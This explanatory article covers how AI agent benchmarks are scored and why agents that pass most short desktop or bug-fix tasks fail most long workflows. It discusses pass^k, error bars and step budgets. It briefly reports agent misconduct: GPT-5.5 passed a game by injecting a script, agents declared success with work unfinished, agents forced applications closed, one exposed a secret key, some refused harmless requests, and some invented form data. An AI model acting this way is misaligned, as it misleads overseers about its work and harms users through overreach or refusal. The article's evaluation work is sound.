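# Why AI agents score high on simple benchmarks and low on long multi-step ones, and how saturated tests mislead

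## What an agent benchmark measures, and what a score of 70 percent means

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools such as a web browser, a desktop or a command line to pursue a goal given in ordinary language. It takes an action, receives the result and takes the next action until it stops. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a method for scoring them. Developers use benchmarks to compare agents and track progress from one model to the next. They usually report a single number, the success rate, which is the share of tasks an agent passes.

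An agent may pass 70 or 80 percent of the tasks in one benchmark and only a fifth of those in another, even though both are described as testing the same skill. Whether the high figure is too generous or the low one too harsh depends on details that the percentages leave out. A single short task contains most of these details.

### One task from instruction to verdict

*OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) contains 369 everyday computer tasks for Ubuntu, a version of the Linux operating system. One task starts with an image open in GIMP, a free image editor, and the user wants the background layer made green and the object layer left unchanged. This takes at least six clicks or keystrokes, which is the median for the benchmark according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress.

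Every run begins from the same state. A configuration file names a snapshot of a virtual machine (a simulated computer that software can reset), and setup commands copy in the image and open it. Xie and colleagues start many tasks partway through the work like this, with files already open, because people often want help at that point.

The harness is the software between the model and the machine. It shows the model its environment, carries out its actions and manages its memory. Here the harness sends the instruction and a screenshot, sometimes with an accessibility tree, a text list of the buttons and windows on the screen. The model responds with a line of Python code, such as a command to click at a pair of coordinates. The harness then completes the round, called a step, by executing the line, taking a new screenshot and sending it back with the last few exchanges.

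The run ends when the agent issues the command DONE, issues FAIL to declare the task impossible, or uses up its step budget, which Xie and colleagues set at 15 actions. FAIL is the right answer for 30 of the 369 tasks, which ask for something the software cannot do.

When the agent finishes, a checker scores the result. A script may first save a file or bring a window to the front. A getter function then fetches the relevant piece of the final state, such as the edited file, and an evaluator function compares it with the intended result. Because only the final state counts, an agent loses nothing by taking an unexpected route, such as editing a spreadsheet with a Python script instead of the menus. Xie and colleagues concede that they found no efficient way to detect hidden side effects.

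An agent's score depends on the model, the harness and the budget. In XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025), which presents the group's corrected edition of its OSWorld benchmark, OpenAI's o3 scored from 9.1 to 23.0 percent depending on its step budget. Epoch AI notes that on the official leaderboard, agents that can run code do considerably better than those limited to the graphical interface.

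### Full marks, part marks and the human baseline

Pass or fail is enough for a simple task like making a background green. Under binary completion, a task counts only if the agent meets every requirement. This becomes crude on long tasks, where an agent that missed one final verification gets zero, the same as one that did nothing. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a successor to OSWorld with much longer workflows, therefore divides each task into checkpoints, 27.25 on average. It keeps binary completion as its main measure and adds a partial score, which Epoch AI defines as the average fraction of checkpoints an agent satisfies per task.

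An agent can have a partial score of 96 percent and a binary completion rate of zero if it satisfies 26 of 27 equally weighted checkpoints in every task. Another agent could score 96 percent on both measures by completing 96 percent of tasks and satisfying no checkpoints in the rest. Which measure matters more depends on what happens to the unfinished work. If someone reviews a draft expense claim and has to correct only one amount, the agent has still saved them most of the effort, and the partial score reflects that. Binary completion matters more if the claim goes straight to the accounts department, because nobody corrects the amount first.

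A human baseline is the score or time that people achieve on the same tasks. For OSWorld, it is 72.36 percent, with a median time of 112 seconds per task. The testers were mostly computer science students with basic software skills who had not seen the tasks or programs before. An agent that completes 75 percent of the tasks therefore does better than capable newcomers, but the baseline doesn't include people who use programs such as GIMP every day. No one knows exactly why the testers failed some tasks. Epoch AI assumes a mixture of vague instructions, weak motivation and broken tasks.

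A long-horizon task is one whose outcome depends on many linked steps and on information that the agent must carry between them. Researchers often measure its length by how long a person needs to complete it. They can also use skilled people's completion times to estimate a model's time horizon, which is the length of task that the model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50 percent.

### Two agents that both score 70 percent

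Suppose two agents each score 70 percent on the same 100 tasks. Agent A passes 70 of the tasks every time and fails the other 30 every time, while agent B has a 70 percent chance of passing each task. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) points out that accuracy alone cannot distinguish predictable failure from random failure at the same rate. A user can learn which 30 tasks not to give agent A, but has to check agent B's work on every task.

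*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a test of customer-service agents, introduced a measure that separates the two. Pass^k is the chance that an agent succeeds at a task in all of k separate attempts, averaged over tasks. An older measure, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of the k attempts succeeds. For agent B, pass^5 is 0.7 to the fifth power, or 17 percent. For agent A, it is still 70 percent.

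| Measure | Agent A: 70 of 100 tasks always pass | Agent B: every task passes 70% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Single attempt | 70% | 70% |
| pass^3 | 70% | 34% |
| pass^5 | 70% | 17% |
| pass^8 | 70% | 6% |
| pass@5 | 70% | 99.8% |

Agent B looks close to perfect if someone keeps the best of five attempts, and close to useless if all five must work.

In practice, an evaluator has to estimate these chances. The evaluator runs each task n times, counts c successes and calculates the share of all possible groups of k runs that contain only successes, which is C(c,k)/C(n,k). A task with 8 successes in 10 runs has an estimated pass^5 of 56/252, or 22 percent. The evaluator averages over tasks last because, as Milletarì and Kundu (2026) warn in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, raising the overall score to the power k generally gives a different number.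 An agent that passes half its tasks 90 percent of the time and the other half 50 percent of the time also scores 70 percent, but its pass^5 is 31 percent. Agents A and B are the two extremes, since an agent that averages 70 percent must have a pass^5 between 17 and 70 percent.

Real agents seem to fall between types A and B, with some tasks they nearly always pass, some they never pass, and many they pass only sometimes. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe et al., 2026) reports results from repeated runs of OSWorld tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 70.2 percent on single attempts and had a pass^3 of 61.2 percent. A type B agent would have had a pass^3 of about 35 percent, so this model is much closer to type A. GPT-5 in a harness called Agent S3 solved about 78 percent of the tasks at least once in ten attempts but only about 36 percent all ten times,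 so it solved about 42 percent on some attempts and failed them on others. In an early result from *τ-bench*, GPT-4o fell from about 61 percent on single attempts at retail tasks to about 25 percent at pass^8, where a type B agent would have fallen to about 2 percent.

An agent's average score can stay nearly the same across runs while its results on individual tasks change, because gains on some tasks offset losses on others. *AgentLens* (2026), an evaluation of coding agents, ran one configuration five times. Of 32 test points, 15 passed every time, one failed every time and 16 varied, yet the overall quality index had a mean of 67.28 and a standard deviation of less than one point. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) repeated 50 tasks and also found that averages barely moved, although results varied on 18 percent of the tasks for the steadiest model and 46 percent for the least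 steady.

Switching off the randomness in how a model picks its words did not fix this in the three smaller models that Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues tested. Two became more reliable and one less, and all three still did worse over three attempts than over one. Rabanser and colleagues ran 15 models five times per task on two benchmarks and found that reliability improved only slightly over 24 months of releases, while accuracy rose much more. One of their two task sets had only 26 tasks, because an earlier audit had found errors in the other 24. Whatever the exact trend, they are right that an agent that succeeds on 90 percent of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but an unacceptable autonomous system.

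### How much of the score is luck

Even the first digit of a benchmark score may owe something to chance. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the tasks as a random draw from a much larger pool of possible tasks. A different draw would have given a different score, and the standard error measures the typical size of that wobble. With s for the success rate and n for the number of tasks,

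standard error = √(s(1 − s)/n).

The standard error of a 70 percent score on 100 tasks is √(0.7 × 0.3/100), or 4.6 percentage points. A 95 percent confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side, from about 61 to 79 percent. On the 361 OSWorld tasks that evaluators now commonly use, the standard error is 2.4 points.

A comparison between two models is even less certain than a single score, because both scores have sampling error. If one model scores 70 percent and another 80 percent on 100 tasks, the standard error of the gap is 6.1 points and the confidence interval includes zero. When both models attempted the same tasks, Miller recommends comparing their results task by task. The same tasks tend to be hard for both models, and this method removes that shared difficulty from the comparison. If the correlation between the two sets of results is 0.5, the standard error in this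 example falls to 4.3 points and the ten-point gap becomes statistically significant.

Running each task five times would cut agent B's standard error from 4.6 points to about 2. More runs would not change agent A's, because its results never vary and all the uncertainty comes from which tasks the builders happened to choose. Milletarì and Kundu give a simulated example with 20 tasks, each run 20 times. The correct standard error is 7.3 points, but an analyst who counts the 400 runs as 400 separate tasks gets 2.5 and will find differences between models that do not exist.

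This arithmetic accounts only for chance. It assumes that the checker marks correctly and that the tasks resemble the work people care about. It also leaves out contamination, the presence of a benchmark's tasks or answers in a model's training data, which can raise a score without widening its error bar.

A benchmark is saturated when the top models score near its ceiling and evaluators can no longer reliably tell them apart. That ceiling may be below 100 percent because some tasks are faulty. Epoch AI, for example, found serious errors in about 10 percent of OSWorld's tasks. A benchmark is stagnant when the top models are equally hard to tell apart but score far below the ceiling. Epoch AI interprets saturation on OSWorld to mean that a model can do simple, realistic tasks on Linux with popular open-source programs, which is a real ability but a much narrower one than general computer use.

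### The claims in dispute

Critics of short benchmarks argue that high scores overstate how ready agents are for work. *OSWorld 2.0* argues that older desktop tasks are short and narrow, while deployment requires agents to complete whole workflows. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026), a synthesis of 27 papers, similarly argues that benchmark gains often hide recurring kinds of failure.

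The critics also attribute the lower scores on harder tests to the tasks' length and realism. Albayaydh and colleagues report that failures compound faster than task length grows, and that agents that succeed at the parts of a job do not reliably complete the whole. This explanation is plausible, but harder benchmarks usually also differ in their scoring, step budget and checker, so a lower score alone does not show that length is the cause.

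Saturated tests may also mislead the public about how far AI has come. Their scores still appear in announcements and headlines after the tests have stopped separating the best models, and a reader can easily mistake a near-perfect score on simple tasks for general competence.

Others would argue that low scores on new tests understate what agents can do, or soon will. A tight step limit can cut a score by more than half, as it did for o3. Vague instructions also lower scores. When Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues rewrote OSWorld's instructions to make the success criteria explicit, GPT-5 rose from 57.6 to 68.1 percent on single attempts and from 45.4 to 57.6 percent on pass^3. The rewrites drew on the checking scripts, though, so the agent got hints that an ordinary user might not think to give. Low scores also have not lasted. The best agent at OSWorld's launch in April 2024 passed 12.24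 percent of the tasks, and two years later Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues cited agents that scored above the human baseline.

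## The same agents on short and long computer tasks

In June 2026, XLANG Lab and its collaborators released a successor to OSWorld with much longer tasks. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, which had scored 83.5 percent on OSWorld-Verified, completed 20.6 percent of the new tasks, with a partial score of 54.8 percent. This drop is central to *OSWorld 2.0*'s argument against short benchmarks.

The 63-point drop is far too large to be luck, since the standard errors are about 2 points for the first score and 4 for the second. Its cause is less clear, because the new tasks are longer, involve more programs and have stricter pass conditions. Two other benchmarks help separate these factors. *ClawBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports low scores on web tasks that usually take people less than five minutes. *Odysseys* (Jang, Koh and colleagues, 2026) reports that one agent's score on long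 web tasks rose by 32 points when its step budget was doubled.

### What changed between the two editions of OSWorld

The 108 tasks in *OSWorld 2.0* take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours, compared with about two minutes in the first edition. The 1.6-hour figure is approximate because two annotators timed each task and gave a range, such as 10 to 30 minutes. Claude Opus 4.7, taking one action at a time, averaged 318 steps per task, while agents in the first edition averaged about 30.

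Much of the extra work is carrying information from one program to another. About three-quarters of the tasks involve at least two applications or services. The developers built 31 websites for the benchmark, including an email inbox, a bank and a team chat, because live sites change their layouts and block automated visitors. Some tasks change while the agent is working, such as when a manager posts a new rule after the agent has begun an order form. In others, a document is missing or two records conflict, and the agent has to question a simulated user, which is a language model given a few fixed facts about the task.

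Scripts check most of the roughly 27 checkpoints in each task. A language model judges the rest, such as whether an email suits its context, and its judgments make up 11.5 percent of the total score. Two people completed each task before it entered the benchmark, which is good evidence that the tasks are feasible. But they were looking for faults in the tasks, so their results can't serve as a human baseline like the 72 percent that newcomers scored on OSWorld.

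The results below come from runs limited to 500 steps, with each model at its highest reasoning setting. Some agents could send several actions in one step, which *OSWorld 2.0* calls batching.

| Agent | Actions per step | Tasks completed | Partial score | Approximate cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Several | 20.6% | 54.8% | $72 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | One | 18.5% | 49.3% | $76 |
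| Claude Opus 4.7 | Several | 18.2% | 48.9% | $34 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | One | 13.9% | 49.1% | $36 |
| GPT-5.5 | Several | 13.0% | 49.5% | $26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | One | 8.3% | 41.5% | $22 |

With 108 tasks, the order near the top is uncertain. Opus 4.8 leads GPT-5.5 by 7.6 points, and the standard error of that gap is about 5 points, assuming the two sets of results are independent.

Failed runs earned, on average, less than half the available credit, so the partial scores don't mean that agents nearly finished most tasks and lost them on technicalities. Opus 4.8 earned full credit on the fifth of the tasks it completed, so to average 54.8 percent overall it must have earned about 43 percent of the credit on the rest. The same calculation gives 42 percent for GPT-5.5.

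### An expense claim in 493 steps

In one of the better failed runs, the agent has to claim back a user's costs for attending NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, and giving a talk at Stanford. The instruction directs the agent to receipts in an email inbox, charges in a bank account, files on the desktop and an earlier claim that contains the user's personal details. The travel policy is already open on the screen.

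*OSWorld 2.0* traces the run through five applications. The agent starts with the policy, where it finds the accounting code for each type of expense, such as 10120 for conference airfare. It then searches the inbox, which holds the conference receipt, two flight itineraries and receipts for two Airbnb stays. One Airbnb receipt lists four nights at $461.50, a service fee of $260.61 and taxes of $247.38. The agent needs the total, $2,353.99, rather than any of the other figures.

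At step 139 the agent opens the old claim to find the employee number and cost centre, which appear nowhere else. About a hundred steps later it filters the bank transactions for travel and matches four charges to the receipts. It writes a Python script to assemble three supporting documents, then fills in five expense lines, attaches the documents and chooses an approver. It submits the claim at step 492 of the 500 allowed.

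The agent got 76 percent of the credit. It made small errors in the location for the daily allowance and left a few images out of the attachments. The run fails under binary completion, and an accounts department might well have returned the claim too. The task is also harder than filling in a simple form, because a new email changes the claim partway through and the records contain an inconsistency that only the user can resolve.

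The work is varied as well as long. The agent reads a policy, compares receipts, writes code and fills in a form. If it misreads a code at step 9, that code would end up in the wrong field almost 300 steps later. An agent has more chances to make such an error in a long task, and is less likely to notice it if the original document is no longer in view.

### Completion by task length

*OSWorld 2.0* also divides its tasks by estimated human time. The table gives the share that each of four agents completed.

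| Estimated human time | Number of tasks | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | MiniMax M3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 45 minutes | 25 | 24.0% | 20.0% | 12.0% | 8.0% |
| 45 to 90 minutes | 21 | 19.0% | 19.0% | 14.3% | 9.5% |
| 90 to 137 minutes | 24 | 16.7% | 16.7% | 8.3% | 4.2% |
| 137 to 163 minutes | 21 | 4.8% | 5.0% | 9.5% | 0% |
| 163 to 360 minutes | 17 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

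None of the four completed a task in the longest group. This is the main evidence for the claim in *OSWorld 2.0* that length remains a hard limit for current agents. The groups are small, though. An agent with a 10% chance of completing each task would still have about a one-in-six chance of failing all 17 in the longest group. Bad luck is a less likely explanation when all four agents fail, but they attempted the same tasks, which may be hard for reasons other than length.

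The top row matters more for explaining the drop from OSWorld. The leading agents score roughly 80 percent on the first edition, yet the best of these four completed only 24 percent of the tasks that take a person less than 45 minutes. Those tasks are still much longer than two minutes, so some drop is expected. But within the new benchmark, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 did only slightly worse on tasks of around two hours than on the shortest ones, so something besides duration was already lowering their scores on the shortest tasks.

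A comparison with how long tasks take people supports this. *OSWorld 2.0* classifies a task as hard for agents if five models' average partial score on it is below 30 percent, and easy if it is above 70 percent. Of the tasks that take a person more than two hours, 76 percent are hard for agents, but so are 44 percent of those that take less than half an hour. Only 11 percent of these shorter tasks are easy for agents.

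### Why the runs failed

Agents could generally click, type and write code, but more often failed because they lost track of the facts. In a purchase-order task, a manager sends chat messages after the agent has started, raising the hardware budget from $1,000 to $2,000 and changing the approved supplier. An agent that reads the rules only once, at the start, fills in the form according to outdated rules. GPT-5.5 edited the spreadsheet's underlying file and overwrote a row it should have left alone, while Opus 4.7 kept the spreadsheet intact but missed a late approval.

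Agents also stopped too soon. For *OSWorld 2.0*, GPT-5.5 labelled the behaviour in one run per task for four models, and people then checked the labels. In about 80 percent of the runs by GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, the agent stopped or declared success with important work unfinished or unchecked. All the agents spent less than 7 percent of their activity recovering from and repairing mistakes.

A higher limit would probably not have helped GPT-5.5, which ran short of steps or time in only one of 108 runs. Its score was about the same with 150, 300 or 500 steps. Opus 4.7 ran short in 26 runs, so the limit may have prevented it from completing some tasks.

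Some failures come from the way the harness connects the model to the screen. In a hotel-booking task, an advertisement drifts across the page and covers the results. The agent finds the close button in a screenshot, but by the time it clicks, the button has moved. More reasoning can't solve this, but a harness that let the model watch the screen continuously might. Six of the 108 tasks involve moving targets. Agents can sometimes get around them. GPT-5.5 passed a browser game by injecting a script that read the pixels and pressed the keys, so the run counted as a success without testing the agent's timing.

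The scoring may have caused other failures. In 31 to 43 percent of runs, depending on the model, the labels record a plausible mismatch between the intended result and what the environment or checker registered. In a visa application, Opus 4.7 noticed that the applicant's bank certificate was $6,000 short, obtained a new one from the simulated user and submitted the form. According to *OSWorld 2.0*, it then lost credit because of how the evaluator standardised its answers. The labels mark suspected problems, so they can't be used to calculate a corrected completion rate, but the true rate could be somewhat higher than the published one.

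Completion can also overstate how well an agent did, because it leaves out most side effects. Opus 4.7 bypassed the visible interface in 45 of the 108 tasks and GPT-5.5 in 27, for example by changing system settings or forcing applications to close. In one run, an agent uploaded a code project but exposed a secret key stored in one of the project's files. *OSWorld 2.0* reports such problems in a separate safety audit.

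### How to read later scores on OSWorld 2.0

Scores on the first OSWorld rose quickly, so the 20.6 percent result from June 2026 may not be a lasting limit.

But later scores are easy to misread. *OSWorld 2.0* warns that results are comparable only within the same official release, because changes to the tasks, websites or code can affect them. The June results use the release dated 24 June 2026. Even within that release, Opus 4.8 scores 18.5, 20.6, 49.3 or 54.8 percent, depending on the measure and whether the agent could batch its actions.

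A later claim of 65 percent would therefore be a threefold improvement if it referred to binary completion, but a gain of about ten points if it referred to partial score. To tell how much of the rise is progress, a reader also needs to know whether the agent attempted all 108 tasks, how many steps it had and which release it ran on.

### Everyday errands on live websites

ClawBench tests agents on shorter tasks in a less controlled setting. Its 153 tasks involve buying, booking or applying for something on 144 live websites. A year earlier, Xue, Qi and colleagues had tested web agents on live sites with Online-Mind2Web, a set of 300 tasks on 136 sites introduced in *An Illusion of Progress?* (2025). Zhang and colleagues classify those tasks as read-only because the agent only looks things up.

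Real orders would be expensive, so Zhang and colleagues block the last step. A person first completes each task and identifies the network request that would place the order or send the application. The agent then works on the real site, and a browser extension intercepts that request before it reaches the company. Claude Sonnet 4.6 compares the agent's run with the person's and grades it pass or fail.

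Sonnet 4.6 was also the best of the eight models tested, at 33.3 percent. Qwen 3.5 scored 26.1 percent, GLM-5 24.2 percent and GPT-5.4 only 6.5 percent. There were 68 tasks that no model completed. The judge doesn't seem to explain the low scores, because human reviewers passed 34.6 percent of Sonnet 4.6's runs and 8.5 percent of GPT-5.4's.

Task length doesn't explain much either. People took a median of 266 seconds per task, a little over twice the median for OSWorld, and completed nine in ten tasks within about seven and a half minutes.

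Neurohive's *ClawBench*, an article about the benchmark, makes the contrast with older tests sound more general than it is. It compares the 33 percent with traditional benchmarks on which "AI agents score 65–75%", but Zhang and colleagues' saturation chart covers only one model, Sonnet 4.6. The range is plausible for that model, since Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues measured it at 70.2 percent on OSWorld, but it doesn't describe agents in general. The article also says that agents on the older benchmarks work with static copies of web pages, which is wrong for OSWorld, where they operate a working Ubuntu desktop.

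Several things other than ability at the task lower the scores. Zhang and colleagues examined 26 of Sonnet 4.6's failures and assigned one or more causes to each:

| Cause of failure | Runs out of 26 |
|---|---|
| Blocked by an anti-bot check | 8 |
| Stopped before the final submission | 7 |
| Stuck at login or sign-up | 5 |
| Chose the wrong version of a product | 4 |
| Repeated actions without progress on a changing page | 3 |
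| Invented information for a form | 2 |

Sonnet 4.6 failed 102 tasks. If the sample is typical, leaving out the tasks that ended at an anti-bot check would raise its score to about 42 percent, and leaving out the login failures as well would raise it to at most about 50 percent. These are rough estimates, because the sample is small and Zhang and colleagues spread it across task categories. The estimates suggest that the barriers account for a large part of the shortfall but leave another large part unexplained.

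Whether to leave such cases out depends on what one wants to know. A person who asks an agent to apply for a flat on Zillow, a property site, needs the application to arrive. GLM-5 failed a test there that required it to press and hold a button, then went to a different property site. This is a failure for the user, but it is less informative as a measure of the model, because the score would rise if Zillow started admitting agents, even if the model stayed the same.

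Early exits distort the lowest scores even more. GPT-5.4 ended 85 of its 153 runs itself. It made a median of four tool calls per run, and in at least half of its runs the browser sent no network requests. Its 6.5 percent score largely reflects runs that hardly began. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite went idle in 131 runs, and GLM-5 reached the 30-minute limit in 69. Zhang and colleagues also describe agents whose safety policies led them to refuse harmless requests.

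They are less convincing when they attribute many failures to hesitation at the final step. Their main example is an order from Soko Glam, a cosmetics shop. Sonnet 4.6 put the right products in the basket and went to the checkout, but the record ends after 173 seconds, while the agent is typing a street address. An agent reluctant to buy would be unlikely to stop halfway through a word, so an interruption in the harness seems at least as likely.

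Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they tested each model in one harness, OpenClaw, and that another harness might produce different results. This matters when they contrast their scores with those reported on OSWorld and WebArena, an older web benchmark, because other teams presumably used other harnesses.

### What happened when the step budget doubled

Odysseys has 200 long web tasks. To build it, Jang and colleagues collected browsing histories from 248 people and used a language model to join short sessions into 90 longer tasks. They wrote another 30 themselves and selected 80 harder ones from a larger set that a language model had generated. In one task, the agent must find ten knee surgeons in New York whose profile pages mention a particular type of operation, list them in a spreadsheet, keep every page open and say which hospitals appear most often. Agents have to browse and compare,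 but they don't have to buy anything or submit forms.

A language model judges each task's requirements separately, about six per task, and the agent completes the task only if it meets them all. With a limit of 100 steps, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 44.5 percent of the tasks, including 97.8 percent of the easy ones, 71.7 percent of the medium ones and 11.0 percent of the hard ones. Judging by these figures alone, the agent seems able to complete short tasks but very few long ones.

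But 39 percent of its runs had reached the limit. When Jang and colleagues gave it 200 steps, its score kept rising:

| Steps allowed | Tasks Claude Opus 4.6 completed |
|---|---|
| 100 | 44.5% |
| 120 | 50.5% |
| 150 | 59.5% |
| 180 | 67.0% |
| 200 | 76.5% |

For this agent, the limit caused more than half of the original shortfall. A lack of steps may also explain some of the rest, since 14.5 percent of runs reached the new limit. Jang and colleagues calculate that the score would have been 86 percent if all of those runs had eventually succeeded, but that assumption is optimistic. In one run that used all 200 steps, the agent used 140 of them to compare hotel prices for a weekend in New York and never wrote the trip plan the user wanted.

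Extra steps helped Opus 4.6 only because it was still making progress. Qwen 3.5-9B, a much smaller model, completed one of 76 hard tasks by step 100 and no more by step 200, while Opus 4.6 went from about 10 percent to 64.5 percent on the same tasks. GPT-5.5 also did not improve with more steps on OSWorld 2.0, although it was a far stronger agent than Qwen and had already earned about half the credit there. A low score under a tight step limit could therefore mean that the agent ran out of steps or that it had stopped making progress, and the test has to be repeated with a looser limit to tell which.

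The limit also matters in practice. One hundred steps took Opus 4.6 about 30 minutes and cost about $2.50 per task, and Jang and colleagues point out that few people would wait even that long. The 44.5 percent score is more relevant for someone waiting at the screen, and the 76.5 percent score for someone who leaves the agent to work overnight.

The amount of work in a step also varies. In Odysseys, GPT-5.4 sent an average of two actions per step and Opus 4.6 sent exactly one, so the same step limit allowed GPT-5.4 about twice as many actions. With batching on OSWorld 2.0, Opus 4.8 made 482 tool calls per task in 103 steps, or almost five per step. Two benchmarks with the same step limit may therefore allow very different numbers of actions.

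The scores also changed when Jang and colleagues evaluated their 100-step runs with the judge from Online-Mind2Web, which gives one verdict on the whole run.

| Agent | Judging each requirement | One verdict on the whole run |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 44.5% | 37.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 33.5% | 21.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 31.0% | 25.0% |
| Qwen 3.5-9B | 13.5% | 18.0% |

Both columns score the same runs, but Opus 4.6 leads Qwen by 31 points in the first and 19 in the second. The first column is probably more accurate. Its judge, which assessed each requirement separately, agreed with people on 93 percent of overall verdicts in a sample of 120 Opus 4.6 runs. The second column's judge agreed on 75 percent and marked as failures about three in ten of the runs that people considered successful.

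GPT-5.4's results show how much a model's score can depend on the test as a whole. Sonnet 4.6 scored five times as high as GPT-5.4 on ClawBench, but GPT-5.4 scored slightly higher on Odysseys. ClawBench ran all eight models in the same harness, whereas Odysseys ran each model with its own recommended settings. The tasks also differ, so the harness may not fully explain the different results. GPT-5.4 sometimes gave up early on Odysseys too, writing a detailed plan and then ending the run after a few steps, but much less often than on ClawBench. Anyone who had seen only the ClawBench result would have badly underestimated GPT-5.4's ability to use the web.

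### What comparisons between benchmarks can show

Claude Sonnet 4.6 is one of the few models with a score on all four benchmarks, so we can compare the benchmarks using a single model.

| Benchmark | Tasks completed | Typical human time | Where the agent works | What counts as a pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | 70.2% | About 2 minutes | Ubuntu desktop | A script accepts the final state |
| ClawBench | 33.3% | About 4 minutes | Live websites, with orders and applications | A judge accepts the run |
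| Odysseys | 31.0% | Potentially hours | Live websites, without purchases | All of about 6 requirements |
| OSWorld 2.0 | 8.3% | About 1.6 hours | Ubuntu desktop and purpose-built websites | All of about 27 checkpoints |

The scores in the table don't decline steadily with task length. The score halves between OSWorld and ClawBench, whose tasks take people only about two minutes longer, and barely changes between ClawBench and Odysseys, whose tasks are far longer. The rows also differ in setting, harness, run limits and the rule for a pass, and four scores can't show how much each of these affects the score.

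The choice of tasks also affects the scores. OSWorld 2.0 filtered task ideas for complexity and looked for situations that earlier tests had neglected, such as rules that change partway through. Odysseys classifies more than half of its tasks as hard. Choosing tasks this way is sensible for finding weaknesses, but it means that the 20.6 percent figure does not estimate the share of all 1.6-hour computer jobs that an agent could complete. A different selection of equally long jobs could give a much higher or lower figure.

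Comparisons between benchmarks are still good evidence for the more modest claim that an agent can pass more than 80 percent of short desktop tasks and fail most of the longer workflows in another test. The step limit doesn't explain the gap for GPT-5.5, nor does strict scoring explain it for Opus 4.8, which earned less than half the credit on the tasks it failed. A company that wants an agent to process expense claims would learn little from the agent's OSWorld score.

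Experiments within a single benchmark are better evidence about causes, because most of the conditions stay the same. On Odysseys, doubling the step budget added 32 points for Opus 4.6, and changing the judge moved the scores of the three leading agents by 6 to 12 points. On OSWorld 2.0, batching added 2 to 4 points for the two Opus models. The two leading agents in the comparison had completion rates at least 20 points lower on that benchmark's longest tasks than on its shortest. These effects can't be added together to explain the whole gap, because they come from different models and tasks. Even the comparison by length is imperfect, because longer workflows may also involve more programs and more hidden information. Isolating the effect of length would require tasks of the same kind, with the same harness and pass rule, that differed only in their number of linked steps.

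## The same agents on short and long programming and office tasks

Programming benchmarks allow a fairer comparison between short and long tasks than computer-use benchmarks do, because most programming benchmarks use the same scoring method. The agent edits a copy of a real project, and a script then runs the project's automated tests, small programs that each check whether one piece of the code behaves correctly. Short-task and long-task benchmarks can therefore use the same pass rule, and sometimes the same projects. Office benchmarks instead score reports and spreadsheets against lists of criteria, so the results depend heavily on whether the agent must meet every criterion.

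### A bug, a feature and a release

SWE-bench Verified, the standard short test, has 500 tasks, most of them bugs that users reported to open-source Python projects. The agent gets the report and the code as it was before the developers fixed the problem. It passes if the tests that failed because of the problem now succeed and a second set of tests that already succeeded still does. The second set checks whether the agent's fix broke something else.

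Fixing a reported bug mostly means finding the fault, since the code around it already works and shows what the repair should look like. Building a feature means writing new code that the rest of the project can use, usually across many files. In *FeatureBench*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) made 200 such tasks by removing working features from 24 projects and asking agents to put them back. They ran each feature's tests, recorded every function the tests used, and removed the functions that a sample of other tests didn't need. The instructions give the names, inputs and outputs of the functions that hidden tests will call, so an agent can't fail just for choosing a different name.

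In *SWE-EVO* (2025), Le, Pham and colleagues gave agents one version of a project and the release notes for the next, which can combine bug fixes, new features and maintenance. The 48 tasks come from seven Python projects. Each task covers only one step between versions, so an agent never has to build on its own earlier changes, as a maintainer would.

The table compares average task sizes. The FeatureBench figures are for tasks that add to an existing project.

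| Average per task | SWE-bench | FeatureBench | SWE-EVO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words in the instructions | 195 | 4,818 | 2,391 |
| Lines in the reference solution | 33 | 790 | 611 |
| Files in the reference solution | 1.7 | 15.7 | 20.9 |
| Tests the agent must get working | 9 | 63 | 81 |
| All tests | 121 | 302 | 874 |

### How far the programming scores fall

Claude Opus 4.5 passed 74.4 percent of SWE-bench Verified but only 11.0 percent of FeatureBench. GPT-5.2 passed 72.8 percent of SWE-bench Verified but only 22.9 percent of SWE-EVO. The SWE-bench Verified scores may overstate the models' ability, since the models could have seen the published fixes in training, but the drops are still large.

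Harder projects don't explain the FeatureBench result. When Zhou and colleagues looked only at tasks from projects that also appear in SWE-bench, Opus 4.5 did even worse, at 5.2 percent. Gemini 3 Pro, which had scored 74.2 percent on SWE-bench Verified, completed none of these tasks.

The harness may explain some of the SWE-EVO result. Le and colleagues took their SWE-bench scores from the benchmark's website, which used a simple command-line harness, but ran their own tasks in two others, SWE-agent and OpenHands. GPT-5.2 scored 22.9 percent in SWE-agent and 18.8 percent in OpenHands, a difference of two tasks. The difference was much larger for two models from the Chinese company Zhipu AI. GLM-5 scored 37.5 percent in SWE-agent and 8.3 percent in OpenHands, and GLM-4.7 scored 39.6 and 4.2 percent. These results also contradict the paper's headline claim that the best model, GPT-5.4, completes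 only 25 percent of tasks. With 48 tasks, the 95 percent confidence interval around that 25 percent runs from 15 to 39 percent, but luck can't plausibly explain why GLM-4.7 completed 19 tasks in one harness and two in the other. GLM-5's score is 35 points below its SWE-bench Verified score when run in SWE-agent and 64 points below it in OpenHands.

Task size doesn't determine the score either. Two models that ran in OpenHands on both of the longer benchmarks scored higher on SWE-EVO than on FeatureBench. DeepSeek V3.2 scored 20.8 percent on SWE-EVO and 5.5 percent on FeatureBench, while Qwen3-Coder scored 14.6 and 3.5 percent. The two benchmarks' reference solutions are roughly similar in size, and agents had up to 500 steps on FeatureBench but only 100 on SWE-EVO.

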